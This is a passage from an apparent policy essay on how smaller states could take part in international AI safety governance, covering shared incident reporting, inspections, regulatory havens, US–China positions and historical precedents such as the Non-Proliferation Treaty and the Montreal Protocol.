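- **Comparable risk classifications.** A conversion table could show, for example, that any model above California's computing threshold is also above the EU's.
- **Consistent documentation.** Every national project could state its base model, which many now leave out.
- **Compatible incident reports.** Countries could add the language, the base model and the steps to reproduce a failure to the OECD's form.
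- **Multilingual evaluation methods.** The evaluation network has published guidance on automated tests, and Singapore's testing software is free to download.

If Vietnam and Malawi both did this, a Vietnamese hospital that found a dangerous error in a model could send a report, and Malawi's health ministry could find it by searching for the base model and compare it with its own system. Neither country would have to adopt the other's law. Chatham House calls such tools "translation keys" between different systems of rules.

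The five parts would mostly need a small team of lawyers and engineers, so cost isn't the main obstacle. Chatham House describes them as technical and not openly political, but that seems too optimistic for risk classifications. One government may class criticism of its leaders as a harm that AI systems should prevent, while another may class censoring that criticism as a harm. Countries could avoid that dispute for a while by starting with physical injuries, cyberattacks and leaks of personal data.

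Time is also short, because the Dialogue's second and last authorised session is in May 2027. Chatham House does not mention a budget or a group of countries committed to the plan. An agreed list of terms by that session would be a fair test of whether the plan is making progress.

### How smaller states might get in the way

One concern is that poorer governments put development first. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

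This evidence is limited because the published summary does not separate rich governments from poor ones, and a ranking doesn't show that governments would sacrifice safety to get capacity. The ranking does suggest how they might divide a limited budget. For example, a ministry that can hire only one AI specialist may choose someone who can build a service over someone who can test it.

The change in priorities also began in richer countries. Alanoca and Okolo argue that India's AI summit in February 2026, which celebrated sovereignty and "middle powers", moved away from safety and governance. They see it as a continuation of the previous year's summit in Paris.

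A second concern is that governments could use sovereignty to resist inspection. In UN speeches about the Dialogue, many developing countries stressed their right to govern AI themselves and to influence who sits on the scientific panel, while Western governments generally wanted experts chosen on merit. CSIS warns that non-democratic states might use this emphasis on sovereignty to influence the process.

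The conflict would become much sharper if an institution of the kind Finland and Norway propose sent inspectors. Inspectors might need to see the computers, logs and parameters to check how a country uses a powerful model. A government could refuse on the grounds that the machines also hold health records or military data. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have supported both verification and an organisation founded on respect for sovereignty, but they haven't had to say which matters more because nobody has yet asked to inspect anything.

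Published accounts of these forums don't describe any smaller state voting against a safety measure or recording a formal reservation to one, partly because there was little to vote on. The General Assembly approved the Dialogue and panel by consensus, WAICO isn't fully operating, and leaders who disliked the Finland–Norway call could decline to sign it. A missing signature is hard to interpret, since a president may have objected to the text or never considered it.

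### Could a country become a haven for unsafe AI?

A third concern is that some governments will use loose rules to attract AI companies, as tax havens use low taxes to attract profits. This seems unlikely for frontier model training in most smaller states, which have far fewer chips and much less electricity than a developer needs. Moving also wouldn't free a developer from the EU's AI Act, which covers models sold there wherever the developer trained them.

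A more realistic danger is that a company could host a model with its restrictions removed and sell access to it from a country with no relevant law. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 needs only about 18 to 70 H100 chips per copy. Ghana's planned budget would buy enough chips for dozens of copies, so such a haven would need only a fraction of an ordinary national centre's capacity.

There is no documented case of a smaller state relaxing AI safety rules to attract AI business. Uzbekistan competes for data centres on price, with tax breaks and cheap electricity. Kenya and Vietnam have become stricter, with Kenya suspending Worldcoin and Vietnam passing an AI law. But many governments have no AI safety rules to relax, and a company could take advantage of this even if no government offered it as an incentive.

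The clearest loosening of AI regulation in 2026 was the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems. In June, a US executive order created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licences.

Port inspections of foreign ships suggest a possible remedy. Panama and Liberia register a large share of the world's merchant fleet, and shipowners have long used such registries to escape stricter rules at home. Since 1982, European port authorities have cooperated to inspect visiting ships whatever flag they fly. Countries that buy AI services could similarly test them regardless of where the provider keeps its servers. This would protect honest buyers but do little about criminals who want an unsafe model.

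### The larger obstacles are in Washington and Beijing

Smaller states can fairly reply that they aren't the ones blocking binding rules. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS reports that the United States was alone in this opposition, while most countries called for more cooperation.

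The American position matters because no global testing rule can work well if it leaves out the country with three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The US government prefers to spread its standards by selling American technology, which is the purpose of its AI export programme. A White House adviser spoke at the Geneva Dialogue but stressed adoption and economic growth.

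China's position is friendlier to international institutions but also serves its interests. Rules made by consensus at the UN would reduce American influence, and Beijing itself proposed and hosts WAICO. China has not signed the Finland–Norway call. In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants disagreed about whether Chinese officials already take catastrophic risks seriously, and thought that China and the United States might adopt different standards for AI agents.

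If that happened, a country using agents from both powers would have to test them under two systems. A common approach among smaller states would reduce this burden, but neither those states nor the UN could make either power disclose its tests. Chatham House considers the proposed links between governance forums most useful among countries outside the two powers' rivalry.

American and Chinese resistance doesn't excuse other countries from acting. Kenya can record chatbot errors without either power's permission, and Kazakhstan could publish safety tests of its national models now. The rivalry is a much greater obstacle to binding limits on frontier developers than to shared definitions and report forms.

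### Trading access for safety

Smaller states want reliable access to models and chips, while suppliers and their governments want to limit misuse. A supplier might promise a notice period before any cut-off, early access for testing in local languages, or cheap computing time. In return, the buyer could test models before ministries use them, report serious incidents by a deadline, and let inspectors check that nobody had resold its chips.

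Three existing arrangements come close to offering access in exchange for safety commitments, but none is known to make access depend on such a commitment. Pax Silica's members want assurances about models, WAICO plans to match buyers with suppliers, and the leaders behind the Finland–Norway call want every region to have access to trusted evaluation.

Access to AI models is weak leverage. If Washington refused a country an American model, its government could download a Chinese one, which no supplier could then take back. Chips give more leverage because a country has to buy them, install them in a building that inspectors can visit and replace them after about four years. Buyers also need protection against losing access. After the June order, a smaller state would be unwise to accept inspections in return for access that the United States could end overnight.

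Countries could also try to become suppliers themselves. Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. A smaller state with cheap, clean electricity might host some of the computers and ask for guaranteed access in return. It would still depend on foreign partners, but it would have a share in the group.

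The best-known precedent for such a bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty probably slowed the spread of weapons, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. India never joined, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count AI chips, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of a downloaded AI model.

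The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had better results. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. From 1990, richer countries paid into a fund that covered much of the cost of switching. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol. A similar fund for AI could pay for testers and incident records in poorer countries. But companies already had or soon developed replacements for the chemicals, whereas no safe substitute exists for a capable AI model.

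Indonesia's dispute over bird flu may be the closest precedent for what smaller states can do now. In 2007 it stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a system in which countries share samples and manufacturers contribute money and promise some of their vaccines.

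AI developers likewise need information they can't easily collect themselves, such as expert reviews in Kiswahili or Khmer and records of failures in local hospitals. Governments could jointly offer this information in exchange for early access and notice of cut-offs. Withholding it would be more dangerous. Scientists found it harder to track the virus while Indonesia withheld its samples. Similarly, a government that withheld incident reports could leave neighbouring countries using a model that the government knew was faulty.
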